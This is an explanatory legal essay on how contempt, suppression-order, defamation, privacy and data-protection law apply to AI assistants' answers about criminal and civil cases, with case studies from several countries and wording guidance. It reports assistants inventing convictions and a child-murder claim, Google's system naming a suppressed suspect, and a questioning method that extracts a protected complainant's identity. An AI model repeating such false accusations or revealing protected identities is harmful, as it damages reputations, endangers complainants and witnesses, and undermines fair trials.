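Australian courts can punish prejudicial publications, much as English courts do. They also often issue suppression orders, which forbid publication of a name, a fact or a whole case. Under Victoria's Open Courts Act 2013, a judge can make one if it is necessary to prevent a real and substantial risk to the administration of justice. An individual who knowingly breaches an order can go to prison for up to five years.

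In 2018 a court in Victoria, Australia, barred reports of Cardinal George Pell's trial for child sexual abuse because a second trial was due. When the jury convicted him in December, foreign outlets published the verdict. Several Australian outlets then told readers, without naming Pell, that a court had prevented them from reporting a very important story. In 2021, after Australia's highest court had quashed Pell's convictions, the Supreme Court of Victoria fined 12 media companies a total of about A$1.1 million.

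An assistant with web search could have found the foreign reports and named Pell to a reader in Melbourne who asked what the missing story was. The reports were accurate and came from established newspapers, so there was no planted material to detect. To comply with the suppression order, the assistant would have needed to know that the order existed and that the reader was in Australia. Courts can't always publicise these orders widely, because a detailed public list would reveal the information they are trying to suppress.

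New Zealand provides an early example of an automated system revealing a name that a court had suppressed. In December 2018, the man accused of murdering the British tourist Grace Millane had interim name suppression, but Google named him in the subject line of an automated email to subscribers about popular searches in New Zealand. The justice minister, Andrew Little, criticised the company, and in July 2019 Google suspended the emails there. The system had selected the name because many people were searching for it, as happens when a court suppresses a name in a famous case.

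Under New Zealand's Criminal Procedure Act 2011, people who knowingly or recklessly breach a suppression order may go to prison for up to six months, while those who breach one unknowingly face only a fine. A company whose assistant accidentally repeats a suppressed name seems to fall into the second category, though less clearly once someone has told the company about the order.

### Presumption of innocence in France and the European Union

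French law lets an accused person take direct legal action against a publisher. Article 9-1 of the Civil Code applies when, before any conviction, someone publicly presents a person as guilty of acts under investigation. A judge can quickly order the publisher to carry a correction and can award damages. For a breach, French courts have required a definite conclusion that the person is guilty, so reporting that someone is under investigation doesn't by itself breach the article.

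French courts applied this rule to François Ozon's film *Grâce à Dieu*, about men who accused the Catholic priest Bernard Preynat of abusing them as children. Preynat asked the courts to delay the film's release until after his trial. They refused, and took into account a closing text telling viewers that he was presumed innocent, along with the film as a whole and the public interest in its subject. A disclaimer can therefore help in France, but the judges gave no reason to think that a standard notice would protect an answer that otherwise described someone as guilty.

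France also has some narrow criminal prohibitions. Under the press law of 1881, as amended in 2000, a publisher can be fined up to €15,000 for showing an identifiable suspect in handcuffs without consent or for publishing an opinion poll on a defendant's guilt. An assistant that told a French user what share of social media posts described a defendant as guilty would come close to publishing such a poll, particularly if a campaign had produced many of the posts.

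The European Union's Directive 2016/343 requires member states to ensure that public authorities don't refer to suspects as guilty before a court has found them guilty. It doesn't bind newspapers or AI companies. But an assistant often relies on statements by police and ministers, and these can still presume guilt because officials sometimes break the rule.

### India and a comparison of the rules

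India's Contempt of Courts Act 1971 resembles the English law but applies from a later stage. Under section 3, a criminal case is pending once police file a charge sheet or a court issues a summons or warrant. But in 2021, after sensational television coverage of the actor Sushant Singh Rajput's death, the Bombay High Court held that a media trial could interfere with justice even earlier, during the police investigation. India has almost no jury trials, so the law mainly protects investigations, witnesses and judges.

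| Place and rule | When it starts | Test | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1981 Act | Usually arrest | Substantial risk of serious prejudice | Anyone who publishes | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine |
| England and Wales, proposed | Charge | Same risk, plus awareness that proceedings may be active | Anyone who publishes | Left to Part 2 |
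| United States, Rule 3.6 | When a lawyer joins the investigation or litigation | Substantial likelihood of material prejudice | Lawyers in the case and their colleagues | Professional discipline, up to disbarment |
| Victoria, suppression orders | When the court makes the order | Breach of the order | Anyone within its scope who knows of it or is reckless | Five years in prison and a fine |
| New Zealand, name suppression | When suppression takes effect | Publishing the suppressed name | Anyone who publishes | Six months in prison for an individual's knowing or reckless breach |
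| France, Article 9-1 | When an investigation exists | Presenting the person as guilty | Anyone who does so publicly | Correction and damages |
| EU, Directive 2016/343 | When someone becomes a suspect | Referring to the person as guilty | Public authorities | Left to member states |
| India, 1971 Act | Charge sheet, summons or warrant | Substantial interference with justice | Anyone who publishes | Six months in prison and a fine of 2,000 rupees |

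### Is an answer to one user a publication?

The English Act applies only to communications "addressed to the public at large or any section of the public". The Law Commission found no fixed rule for deciding which communications meet this test. Courts are likely to consider the size and nature of the audience, who controls access to it, and the context. An open social media post falls within the Act, but an email to one person normally does not.

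On this basis, Grok's replies on X are publications, because anyone can read them. A Google AI Overview that appears to everyone who runs a common search is probably one too. An answer in a private chat looks more like an email. A user who then posts it publicly becomes a publisher, and the fact that a machine wrote the text is no defence under the Act.

Contempt law could arguably cover an assistant's private answers too. In *R v Sheppard* (2010), an English case about racially inflammatory material on a Californian server, the Court of Appeal held that making material generally accessible was enough to count as publication, even though the evidence showed only that one police officer had downloaded it. An assistant is similarly open to questions from anyone. British broadcasting law also covers some services, such as on-demand television, that send material to different users at different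 times.

But the material in *Sheppard* already existed and was the same for every visitor. An assistant writes a private answer for one person, and the next person may get a different one. That makes the comparison with email stronger, at least when the answer depends on the user's wording. A court might decide otherwise if an assistant gave thousands of people nearly the same paragraph about a defendant. In *R v GS* (2012), the Court of Appeal accepted that sending material to one person could be publication, but it was applying the Obscene Publications Act, which is worded differently.

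Even if private answers count, the risk from each one may be too small to meet the test. English courts judge each publication separately. They did so in 1996, when the Attorney General brought proceedings against several newspapers over their coverage of Geoff Knights, whose trial had collapsed because of publicity, and the court found none of them in contempt. A thousand private answers could similarly do more harm together than any one of them, and the Act gives courts no obvious way to assess their combined effect.

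### Who publishes it, and can a system know that a case is active?

The 1981 Act doesn't define a publisher. The Law Commission had little difficulty treating people who write or post material as publishers, but it was less sure about companies that carry, store or help people find it. In 2012, European e-commerce rules often gave such companies a defence as passive intermediaries. To qualify as a "mere conduit", for instance, a service must not select or modify the information it transmits. An assistant does both when it chooses sources and writes a summary, so its operator looks more like a publisher than the operator of a search engine that only lists links does.

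Usually, nobody at an AI company decides to say anything about a particular defendant. Contempt requires an intention to publish, but courts have not settled whether the company must know what the material contains or need only intend to send it. If it must know, few companies would be liable for an unexpected answer. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts a defamation case in Georgia in which OpenAI denied that ChatGPT's output is publication. The court refused to dismiss the claim and did not explain why.

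The defences also assume a human publisher. An assistant's summary of a court report might be protected as a fair and accurate report, but the Act requires the report to be prompt and in good faith. An answer about a hearing six months ago may not be prompt. It's also unclear whether good faith would depend on the company's general conduct or on how the system produced that answer.

It is similarly difficult to establish whether a company knew that a case was active. Its assistant may retrieve a page reporting that police have charged someone, and even repeat this in its answer. The software isn't a legal person, so a court would have to decide whether to attribute that information to the company. Under English law, a company's knowledge is usually that of the people who act for it, and possibly none of them had seen the page.

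The proposed reform could weaken a company's incentive to check whether proceedings are active. Under the current Act, a company relying on the defence must prove that it took reasonable care, so a system that looks up each case's status would help it. Under the Commission's proposal, the other side would have to prove that the company was aware of a risk that the proceedings were active. Records from that system might be used to prove this, while a company that never checked would have fewer records to disclose. Since the proposal requires awareness only of a risk, a court could avoid this result by holding that a company is aware if it knows that its assistant regularly answers questions about recent arrests, but it isn't clear whether such general knowledge would be enough.

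### An old article in trial week

A newspaper may lawfully publish an article about someone's past misconduct years before that person is arrested, but the publisher may be in contempt if the article is still online when the case becomes active. In the Scottish case *HM Advocate v Beggs (No 2)*, Lord Osborne held that publication continues for as long as people can access the page. Courts in England and Victoria followed this reasoning.

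In *R v Harwood* (2012), Mr Justice Fulford ordered several publishers to take down old articles about allegations against a defendant. He said a juror looking only for current news could easily find earlier reports too. In the same year, the Law Commission doubted that an appeal court would accept the *Beggs* approach, because the publisher has done nothing new and large outlets would have to monitor their entire archives for fresh arrests. The Commission proposed making publishers liable for old articles only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. It also recommended changes in a later report, according to *Changes proposed to contempt law for online publishing*.

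These objections don't apply when an assistant writes a new answer during the trial. If the answer counts as a publication, its date is the day the assistant wrote it, however old the source is. The company also doesn't need to monitor an archive, because the assistant can check the case when the question arrives. An answer can also mix old allegations with current evidence in one paragraph, which makes a juror less likely to notice which came first.

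Removing the original article may not stop an assistant from repeating its claim. A court can identify a web page by its address, as the Law Commission proposed in 2012, but a claim that a model learned in training has no such address. Stored search results may also preserve the text for a while. A judge might try to order the company to stop its assistant from repeating the claim. Under the test the Law Commission describes for injunctions, the judge would have to be sure both that publication would occur and that it would amount to contempt, which is difficult when the assistant's answers vary.

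Most large assistants come from companies outside Britain, so it is also uncertain how contempt law applies when they answer users in England. English criminal courts can act when a substantial part of an offence takes place in England and Wales, but in 2012 the Law Commission found no reported strict liability contempt case with a cross-border element. It gave the example of an American tourist murdered in England, where American news sites could lawfully report details that might prejudice the English trial. An assistant could include those details in an answer to a user who had never visited an American site.

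No court appears to have ruled on whether an assistant's answer can be contempt by publication, and no prosecution over one seems to have been reported. Courts are more likely to face the problem when a juror consults an assistant. In England and Wales, a juror who deliberately researches a case during the trial commits a crime. American judges also forbid such research, but the National Law Review describes how hard it can be to establish which chatbot a juror used, what the juror asked and how the chatbot answered. According to the Review, no court was known to have overturned a civil verdict because a juror had consulted AI.

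## Harm to the people named in an answer

An assistant's answer can harm the people it names long after a court case ends. Contempt law protects the trial, and most of its restrictions end with the case. Some of the people named can rely on defamation law, privacy law, or data protection law, which in Europe requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Courts have only recently begun to apply these laws to AI assistants, and they disagree about how far a company is responsible for a false answer.

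### What a correction can't repair

After a court clears someone of a crime, articles about the arrest stay online and often outnumber those about the outcome. In a Canadian case that began in 2017, a person wants Google to stop showing articles about a dropped criminal charge in searches for their name. The person reported social stigma, lost job opportunities and a physical assault (Karadeglija, 2026, *Google sued by Canada’s privacy watchdog over ‘right to be forgotten’*). An assistant that finds such articles but misses the outcome repeats the accusation as if it were current.

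Complainants, the people who report an offence, can lose their anonymity when an answer names them. In England and Wales, people who report sexual offences have a legal right to anonymity for life, but no verdict or correction can restore it once strangers know their name. An assistant may also harm complainants by treating an acquittal as proof that they lied, when it means that the prosecution didn't prove its case.

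A witness who reads an accusation or their own address in an answer may decide not to testify, and a correction after the trial comes too late. Assistants have also confused witnesses with offenders. In 2023 ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported it.

Civil suits often settle without any finding, so a business accused of fraud may never get a judgment that an assistant could cite in its favour. Customers may also leave before a court rules. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, alleges that a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading false claims in Google's AI Overview, even though the chief executive had explained that they were false (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026)).

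Bystanders such as Michael Mallinson, the Toronto retiree wrongly linked to the Kirk killing, face no charge, so no court will clear them. Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known Canadian fiddler, learned that an AI Overview wrongly called him a sex offender only when a First Nation near Halifax confronted him with it and cancelled his concert. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that the First Nation later apologised publicly. The apology came from people who had already found the error, but MacIsaac couldn't know who else had read the summary.

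### The main disputes so far

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six American defamation suits over AI output in two years. Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* (2025) reported that no American court had awarded damages in such a case by late 2025.

| Dispute | False statement | Legal claim | Latest reported outcome |
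|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host was accused of embezzlement | Defamation | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state attorney general had sued the company | Defamation | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the US Capitol riot | Defamation | Settled, August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | The same activist had criminal convictions and faced sexual assault allegations | Defamation | Judge let the case proceed, July 2026 |
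| Holmen's complaint against OpenAI, Norway | A father had murdered two of his sons | Inaccurate personal data | Pending with the Irish regulator |
| MacIsaac v. Google, Ontario | A musician was a convicted sex offender | Defamation, including a claim of defective design | Withdrawn, July 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers ran subscription scams | Violation of a company's personality rights | Injunction, May 2026; Google said it would appeal |

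In most of these disputes the assistant invented a legal event, such as a conviction or a government lawsuit. Checking court records could have exposed many of these errors. Nobody has shown that a campaign planted any of the claims, so the rulings do not settle what happens when an assistant accurately repeats a lie that somebody else published.

### Whether a disclaimer helps

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the group. Riehl, who was on the group's board, doubted the answer and established within 90 minutes that it was false. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's conclusion that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken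 the output as "actual facts". Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things and had seen repeated warnings about it.

Few people who ask about a defendant know as much as Riehl did. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that this reasoning may become harder to sustain as people trust AI more. In England, Walters would have had to show serious harm to his reputation, which is difficult when one person read the statement and didn't believe it.

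Other courts have given disclaimers less weight. In the Delaware case *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google argued that its warnings defeated the claim by Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist. The judge refused to consider the warnings at that stage because nothing yet showed which ones each user had seen (Adams, 2026). In Munich, Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the court rejected this argument because the AI overview was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign that its content was unreliable.

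Together, these rulings suggest that a general disclaimer under every answer is weak protection outside cases like Walters's. Stating doubt about the specific claim would be more useful to the reader, and probably in court too.

### Fault

American law makes it much harder for public figures to win defamation cases. They must prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to show only negligence. The Georgia court treated Walters as a public figure but held that he would have lost under either standard. He had no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and the judge refused to call a company negligent merely for knowing its product makes mistakes. Walters also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

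Eric Goldman's blog is largely unsympathetic to the claim, but it notes that judging OpenAI by industry practice is difficult because a company that large more or less sets the practice itself.

Wolf River has a stronger case because it is apparently not a public figure and can point to lost contracts. Its estimates of its losses rose from $24.7 million for 2024 to between $110 million and $210 million, which a court may well doubt. The federal ruling of January 2026 concerned only Google's late attempt to move the case out of state court. MacIsaac made a different argument, that the overview's "defective design" made Google liable. He dropped the suit without giving a reason, so no court has tested that argument.

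In the Delaware case, Starbuck lists 22 false outputs from August to October 2025, including claims that he had an assault conviction and had pleaded guilty after a shooting. Adams had to assume at this stage that Starbuck's allegations were true, so the ruling is little indication of whether Starbuck will win. One allegation is that Google's AI said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge accepted that this was possible. It seems more likely that the model made up the number, since chatbots don't normally have access to such records.

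German law doesn't require fault for an injunction. According to the editors' headnotes to LG München I (2026), Munich's regional court treated AI overviews as Google's own content and denied Google the protection that search engines and hosting companies have for other people's material. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability new. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) lists the court's grounds for that theory: the overviews have their own wording, they contain claims that appear in no source, and victims would otherwise have no remedy.

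Days later a Berlin court took a different view, holding that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, favours the Berlin approach. But the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it's weak evidence of how a court would rule if a summary falsely called someone a criminal.

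### What changes once the company knows

Telling the company about an error can strengthen a later claim. Starbuck's letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. Adams held that the letters could support an inference of actual malice if they described the false claims and reached the people responsible. Starbuck will still have to prove what those people knew, and it isn't settled whether they include the legal department.

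The Munich publishers had trouble getting their complaint accepted. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Such a warning is more useful than deleting the claim, because people who have already seen the claim learn what was wrong.

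According to Grünecker, the Munich court suggested that a provider may have to check a disputed answer against its sources after a complaint, even when the violation isn't obvious. The duty is sensible, but it depends on the person named finding out about the answer. Answers vary between users, most appear in private chats, and a defendant in custody can't keep asking an assistant about themselves.

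Data protection law gives people in Europe another route. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint arguing that OpenAI had breached the duty to keep personal data accurate (noyb, 2025). This argument doesn't depend on showing that anyone else believed the answer. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* quotes the objection that a "tiny disclaimer" can't make up for false data.

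The complaint asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. About 20 months after filing, noyb still listed it as pending, which is far too slow for someone whose trial is approaching.

### The German rules on reporting a suspicion

Those disputes concern claims that were false. For an undecided case, an assistant also needs a rule for accusations that may turn out to be true. German courts have developed one for the press, called *Verdachtsberichterstattung* (reporting on suspicions). Before naming a suspect, a publisher has to take these steps:

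1. **Find a minimum of evidence.** A more serious allegation requires more of it. The opening of an investigation isn't enough by itself, though journalists may generally place more trust in official statements.
2. **Hear the person concerned.** The publisher normally asks for a response before publication and reports it.
3. **Avoid prejudgment.** The report has to leave the question of guilt open and include facts in the suspect's favour.
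4. **Establish a public interest.** The matter must be serious enough for the public to need the information, and naming the suspect needs more justification than describing the case.

A report that meets these conditions is lawful even if the suspicion later proves wrong. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the person suspected may then demand a short follow-up saying that the suspicion has not held up, but cannot demand a statement that the original report was wrong.

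Suppose someone asks an assistant about a shop owner arrested for arson. The assistant can look for evidence beyond the arrest and leave the question of guilt open. It can't telephone the owner, so it can only search for a statement from the owner or a lawyer and say so if it finds none. This protects the owner less than the German rule does, because a journalist's call can stop a false story before anyone reads it. The assistant should also avoid presenting silence as suspicious, since lawyers often advise clients not to comment.

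The public interest condition is the hardest to apply. A user's curiosity doesn't create a public interest, but the assistant may not know whether a neighbour or an insurer's investigator is asking.

It's unclear whether German courts would let an AI company rely on this doctrine. If they follow Munich and treat answers as the company's own statements, the company will need a defence like this one whenever its assistant describes an unproven accusation.

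### Keeping the result current

In *GC and Others v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered four people whose requests to remove search results had failed with Google and then with CNIL, the French data protection regulator. One of them had been under investigation over the funding of a political party until a judge closed the case against him. For links about an earlier stage of a criminal case, the ruling works as follows:

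1. The person asks the search engine to remove links that no longer match the current legal position.
2. The company weighs the person's privacy against the public's interest, considering factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time that has passed and the person's role in public life.
3. If privacy outweighs the public's interest, the company removes the links from searches for the person's name.
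4. If the links stay, the company arranges the results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, with at least one page about that position first.

An assistant can take the last step without waiting for a request, because it writes a new text each time. If a court has acquitted someone, the answer should open with the acquittal and mention the arrest afterwards, if at all. But the ruling on this duty concerned lists of links, and the court didn't decide how the duty applies to a summary.

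Even after a search engine removes links to an article from searches for a person's name, the article stays online and still appears for other search terms, so an assistant asked about the event can find it and supply the name. The Canadian privacy commissioner is trying to address part of this problem in the court application over the dropped charge. Karadeglija reports that the commissioner has asked for the removal of related text from Google's AI Mode as well as the links. Google says courts should define any such right and balance it against freedom of expression.

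### Suspects before charge

British privacy law can protect a suspect even from accurate reports. In *Bloomberg v. ZXC* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that a person under criminal investigation generally has a reasonable expectation of privacy about the investigation until they are charged. Bloomberg had reported on an investigation into a businessman, using a confidential letter that British investigators had sent to a foreign government. The businessman won £25,000 for misuse of private information.

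The judges reasoned that many people assume a suspect is guilty despite the legal presumption of innocence, and that the damage can be lasting. A court starts from an expectation of privacy, looks at the circumstances, and then weighs privacy against freedom of expression, so a publisher can still win if the public interest is strong enough.

An assistant could breach this rule by accurately repeating a suspect's name from a foreign website. The rule would matter more if Parliament adopted the Law Commission's proposal to start contempt restrictions at charge, because privacy law would then be one of a suspect's main protections between arrest and charge. Publishers object that the rule shields powerful people, since investigations into large companies can last for years without a charge. The objection is serious, and the public interest test resolves it only for publishers willing to risk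 a lawsuit.

Wikipedia's rule goes further in that it still applies after a charge. For people who aren't public figures, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that a person committed or is accused of a crime, unless a court has convicted them. For public figures, editors may include a noteworthy allegation that several reliable sources have documented, along with any denial.

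The rule is easy to adopt because it doesn't depend on the reader's country. But it suits an encyclopedia, which can wait for a verdict, better than an AI assistant, whose users often want to know what is happening now. The phrase "seriously consider" also leaves editors room for judgement, so they can name a defendant in a case as prominent as Tyler Robinson's.

### When harmless details identify someone

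Leaving out a protected person's name may not conceal their identity, because details that seem harmless separately can identify them together, which is called jigsaw identification. If the details are independent of one another, the number of people who fit all of them is roughly the population multiplied by the share who match each detail.

Suppose a complainant lives in a town of 50,000 people. One report says that the complainant is a woman, which fits half of the residents. Another gives her age as 34, which fits about one in 80, and a third says that she is a nurse, which fits perhaps one in 40. Together, these details fit about eight people (50,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/40). If a fourth report adds that she joined the local hospital last year, perhaps only one of the eight remains, and her colleagues would need fewer details to identify her.

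British newspapers try to prevent this by all leaving out the same details. When a man is on trial for abusing a child in his family, they usually name him and omit the relationship. If a forum post or a foreign site describes the complainant as his daughter, an assistant that also reads the newspaper reports can put the name and the relationship in one sentence, even though each page might be harmless by itself.

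In 2021 Scottish judges sentenced the blogger Craig Murray to eight months in prison for posts likely to identify complainants in the trial of Alex Salmond, Scotland's former first minister. A jury had cleared Salmond, but a court order protected the women's identities.

A conversation with an assistant adds another risk, because the user can supply some of the identifying details. Someone might ask whether the complainant is a teacher, then whether she works at a certain school, and then suggest a name. Even a "no" narrows the possibilities. If the assistant denies wrong guesses but declines to comment on the right one, its refusal confirms the name. It therefore has to treat every guess about a protected person the same way. A filter that looks only for names would miss most of this questioning.

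### The case for naming people

Open justice is the principle that the public should be able to see what courts do and whom they try. Publishing a defendant's name can prompt witnesses or other complainants to come forward. It also protects people who might be mistaken for the defendant. If an assistant says only that police have charged "a local teacher", every teacher in the town may come under suspicion.

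Companies that fear lawsuits may remove too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer before writing certain names, including Brian Hood's. A block like this prevents a false claim from reappearing, but it also removes all true information about the person and anyone else with the same name. Grünecker warns that the Munich approach could encourage overly restrictive moderation. The firm advises on such cases, but the incentive it describes is real. A wealthy defendant can also send companies more complaints than their accuser can.

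Accusers may also be the target of a campaign, as Blake Lively alleged she was. An assistant that leaves out the accusation to protect the accused, but repeats online claims that the accuser is a liar, helps one side. Calling someone a false accuser can also amount to accusing them of a crime, so the German conditions should apply to that claim too, including the need for evidence and for the accuser's response.

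### When the person is a public figure

How much an assistant says about a named person should depend less on their fame than on whether the allegation concerns their use of public power or influence. If prosecutors charge a mayor with taking bribes for building permits, voters need the mayor's name, the charge and the mayor's response. If the mayor's adult son faces a drugs charge, mentioning his relationship to the mayor adds little unless someone alleges that the mayor interfered in the case.

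A private person can also become widely known only because of an accusation, as Robinson did. The public has a clear interest in the charges against him, the hearings and how the state seeks his execution. That interest doesn't extend to everything about his relatives, and it extends even less to someone like Mallinson, who became known through a mistake.

The American distinction between public and private figures determines what a claimant must prove to win a defamation case, but it doesn't make a false answer less harmful. Whether a court had convicted MacIsaac was a matter of fact, however famous he was. His fame probably made the error more damaging, because more people had reason to look him up.

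Public office can justify reporting an allegation earlier and in more detail, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed. If anonymous accounts accuse a minister of assault during an election campaign, the minister's position makes the accusation important but also gives opponents a reason to invent it. An assistant could describe the allegation if a reliable outlet had investigated it and reported the minister's response. If the assistant found only the anonymous posts, it would have no good basis for repeating the details.

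## Neutral wording about a disputed case

An assistant that decides to name someone in an undecided case must also choose how to describe what that person is alleged to have done. Most people would want the wording to be neutral, but neutrality can mean giving each side equal space, giving each claim space in proportion to the evidence, or not saying who should win. These approaches can lead to quite different answers.

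### Equal space, proportion and silence

Suppose prosecutors charge a shop owner with burning down the shop for the insurance money, and the owner blames an electrical fault. An assistant that gives each side equal space writes one paragraph for each explanation. This works reasonably well if both sides have spoken and nobody has tested the evidence yet. But defence lawyers often say little before a trial, so an assistant that needs a second paragraph may fill it with theories from the owner's supporters.

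Giving both sides equal space misleads readers after a verdict. If a jury convicts the owner after hearing fire experts from both sides, an answer that still spends half its length on the electrical-fault explanation creates false balance by suggesting that the question is open. If the owner continues to deny the crime, the answer can report that in one sentence.

Weighing claims in proportion to the evidence works well for facts that someone can check. If the fire brigade's log puts the emergency call at 2.14 a.m. and an anonymous post puts it at midnight, the assistant should use the log. This approach works much less well for guilt before a trial, because most of the published evidence comes from police and prosecutors and the defence has not yet had its chance to challenge it. A proportionate answer would therefore lean heavily towards guilt. If the assistant measured evidence by page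 count, a campaign could also gain space in its answers by publishing more.

An assistant that doesn't say who should win a case can still mislead by leaving out facts. In an arson case, for example, writing "Police found petrol in the owner's garage" is unfair if the assistant omits that the owner repairs lawnmowers, which could explain the petrol. Once a court has ruled, an assistant that writes only "opinions differ about who started the fire" leaves out the most important fact, which is the ruling.

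Before a verdict, an assistant should not say whether the defendant is guilty. It should weigh sources on the facts that can be checked and report the position each side actually takes, even if one is short. After a verdict, it should state the court's finding first.

### Wording by procedural status

| Stage | Suitable wording | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal: alleged | "Police allege that X started the fire" | Police have made the accusation | Whether it is true, and whether charges will follow |
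| Criminal: charged | "Prosecutors have charged X with arson, which X denies" | Prosecutors have brought a case | Whether X is guilty |
| Criminal: convicted | "A jury convicted X of arson" | The jury found the charge proved | Accusations that were not part of the charge |
| Criminal: under appeal | "A jury convicted X, who is appealing" | The conviction stands for now | Whether a higher court will overturn it |
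| Criminal: acquitted | "A jury acquitted X" | The prosecution did not prove its case | Whether the accuser lied |
| Civil: claimed | "Y is suing X and alleges fraud" | Y has filed a claim | Whether any of it is true |
| Civil: dismissed | "A judge dismissed Y's claim because it came too late" | The claim failed for the stated reason | Often, whether the events happened |
| Civil: sent to trial | "A judge ruled that a jury could consider Y's claim" | The claim is strong enough for a jury to hear | Whether a jury would accept it |
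| Civil: settled | "X and Y settled before trial" | The parties ended their dispute | Who was right, unless someone admitted something |
| Civil: found liable | "A jury found X liable for fraud" | Y proved the claim, usually as more likely than not | Whether X committed a crime |

"Dismissed" without a reason is probably the most misleading description of an outcome, because a judge may dismiss a claim when it lacks evidence, when it came too late, or when the law doesn't cover the situation. "Found liable" can also mislead. If a defendant never responds, the court may enter a default judgment without anyone testing the evidence, and the answer should mention this.

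"Alleged" belongs only on the disputed part of a statement. Nobody disputes that someone shot Charlie Kirk, so "the alleged shooting" would be wrong, while "the alleged gunman" is right for Tyler Robinson. The word is also more useful when the text says who made the allegation, since it could be a prosecutor or an anonymous account.

### Loaded labels and questions

An assistant can state the procedural status correctly and still imply guilt with one noun, as in "the killer, who has pleaded not guilty". Some labels for the person who made a complaint can also suggest bias. "Victim" assumes that the offence happened, while "alleged victim" can sound like disbelief, and "accuser" strikes some readers as hostile. The legal term "complainant" avoids most of these problems, as does the person's name where the law doesn't protect their identity.

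Verbs carry similar assumptions. "Admitted" implies that a statement is true and "claimed" suggests that it is false, so "said" is usually safer. "Refused to comment" makes silence sound evasive.

Users' questions can also assume guilt or innocence, as in "Why did Robinson kill Kirk?" or "Why are they framing Robinson?" The assistant should begin its answer to either question by saying that he has pleaded not guilty and that no court has decided whether he killed Kirk. It can then answer what the person probably wants to know, such as what motive prosecutors allege or how the defence has challenged the case, since a correction alone would teach them very little.

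An answer full of "alleged" and "according to prosecutors" can be tiring to read, and people may stop noticing the qualifications. An assistant can instead state the case's status once at the start, attribute each group of claims to its source, and use plain statements for everything that both sides accept.

### Lively v. Wayfarer

Blake Lively starred in the 2024 film *It Ends With Us*, which Justin Baldoni directed and acted in. In December 2024 she accused him and others of sexually harassing her during filming and of launching a smear campaign against her after she complained. Baldoni denied both accusations. He and his company, Wayfarer Studios, countersued for $400 million, alleging defamation and extortion.

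Judge Lewis Liman dismissed the countersuit in June 2025 without making factual findings on the merits, as he later explained in *Opinion and Order* (Liman, 2026). A reader could easily mistake the dismissal for a finding that Lively had told the truth. The defamation claim over the complaint she gave to the New York Times failed because California law protects fair reports of official proceedings, and that protection covered her giving the newspaper an advance copy.

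In April 2026 Liman dismissed Lively's sexual harassment claims and all but three of her other claims. WYSU's *Blake Lively's sexual harassment claims against Justin Baldoni tossed out* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report, explains that she could not sue under the federal employment law because she was an independent contractor, not an employee. Her harassment claims under California law failed because most of the filming took place in New Jersey, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Lights, Camera … Legal Power* (2026).

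Liman's dismissal of the harassment claims did not clear Baldoni of harassment, but "dismissed on a technicality" would also be wrong, because Liman considered Baldoni's behaviour during the filming of a slow dance. He thought that, at least in isolation, it was not far beyond what one might expect between two characters in such a scene. Yet he allowed a jury to hear some of the harassment allegations in support of the retaliation claims.

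Those retaliation claims concerned the alleged campaign. Court TV's *Blake Lively dealt blow as judge dismisses all but three counts* quotes a text message in which one defendant said that a friend who wrote for several magazines was "armed and ready" to place a story accusing Lively of "weaponizing feminism" once the defendants approved. Liman ruled that some of the evidence might allow a jury to conclude that Wayfarer had planned to destroy Lively's career. At that stage a judge decides what a jury could reasonably find, not what happened. The message is evidence that someone was prepared to place a hostile story, but it doesn't show that the story appeared. Publicists also brief friendly journalists as part of their ordinary work.

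The two sides settled on 4 May 2026, two weeks before the trial, so no jury heard the evidence. Associated Press' *Blake Lively and Justin Baldoni settle lawsuit over 'It Ends With Us'* (2026) noted that Baldoni had denied both the harassment and the campaign. In their joint statement, quoted by Good Morning America, the parties recognised that Lively's concerns "deserved to be heard". Her lawyers called the settlement a "resounding victory" and treated those words as an admission, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Blake Lively declares victory as settlement details with Justin Baldoni's Wayfarer released* (2026), but agreeing that a complaint deserves to be heard does not mean agreeing that it is true.

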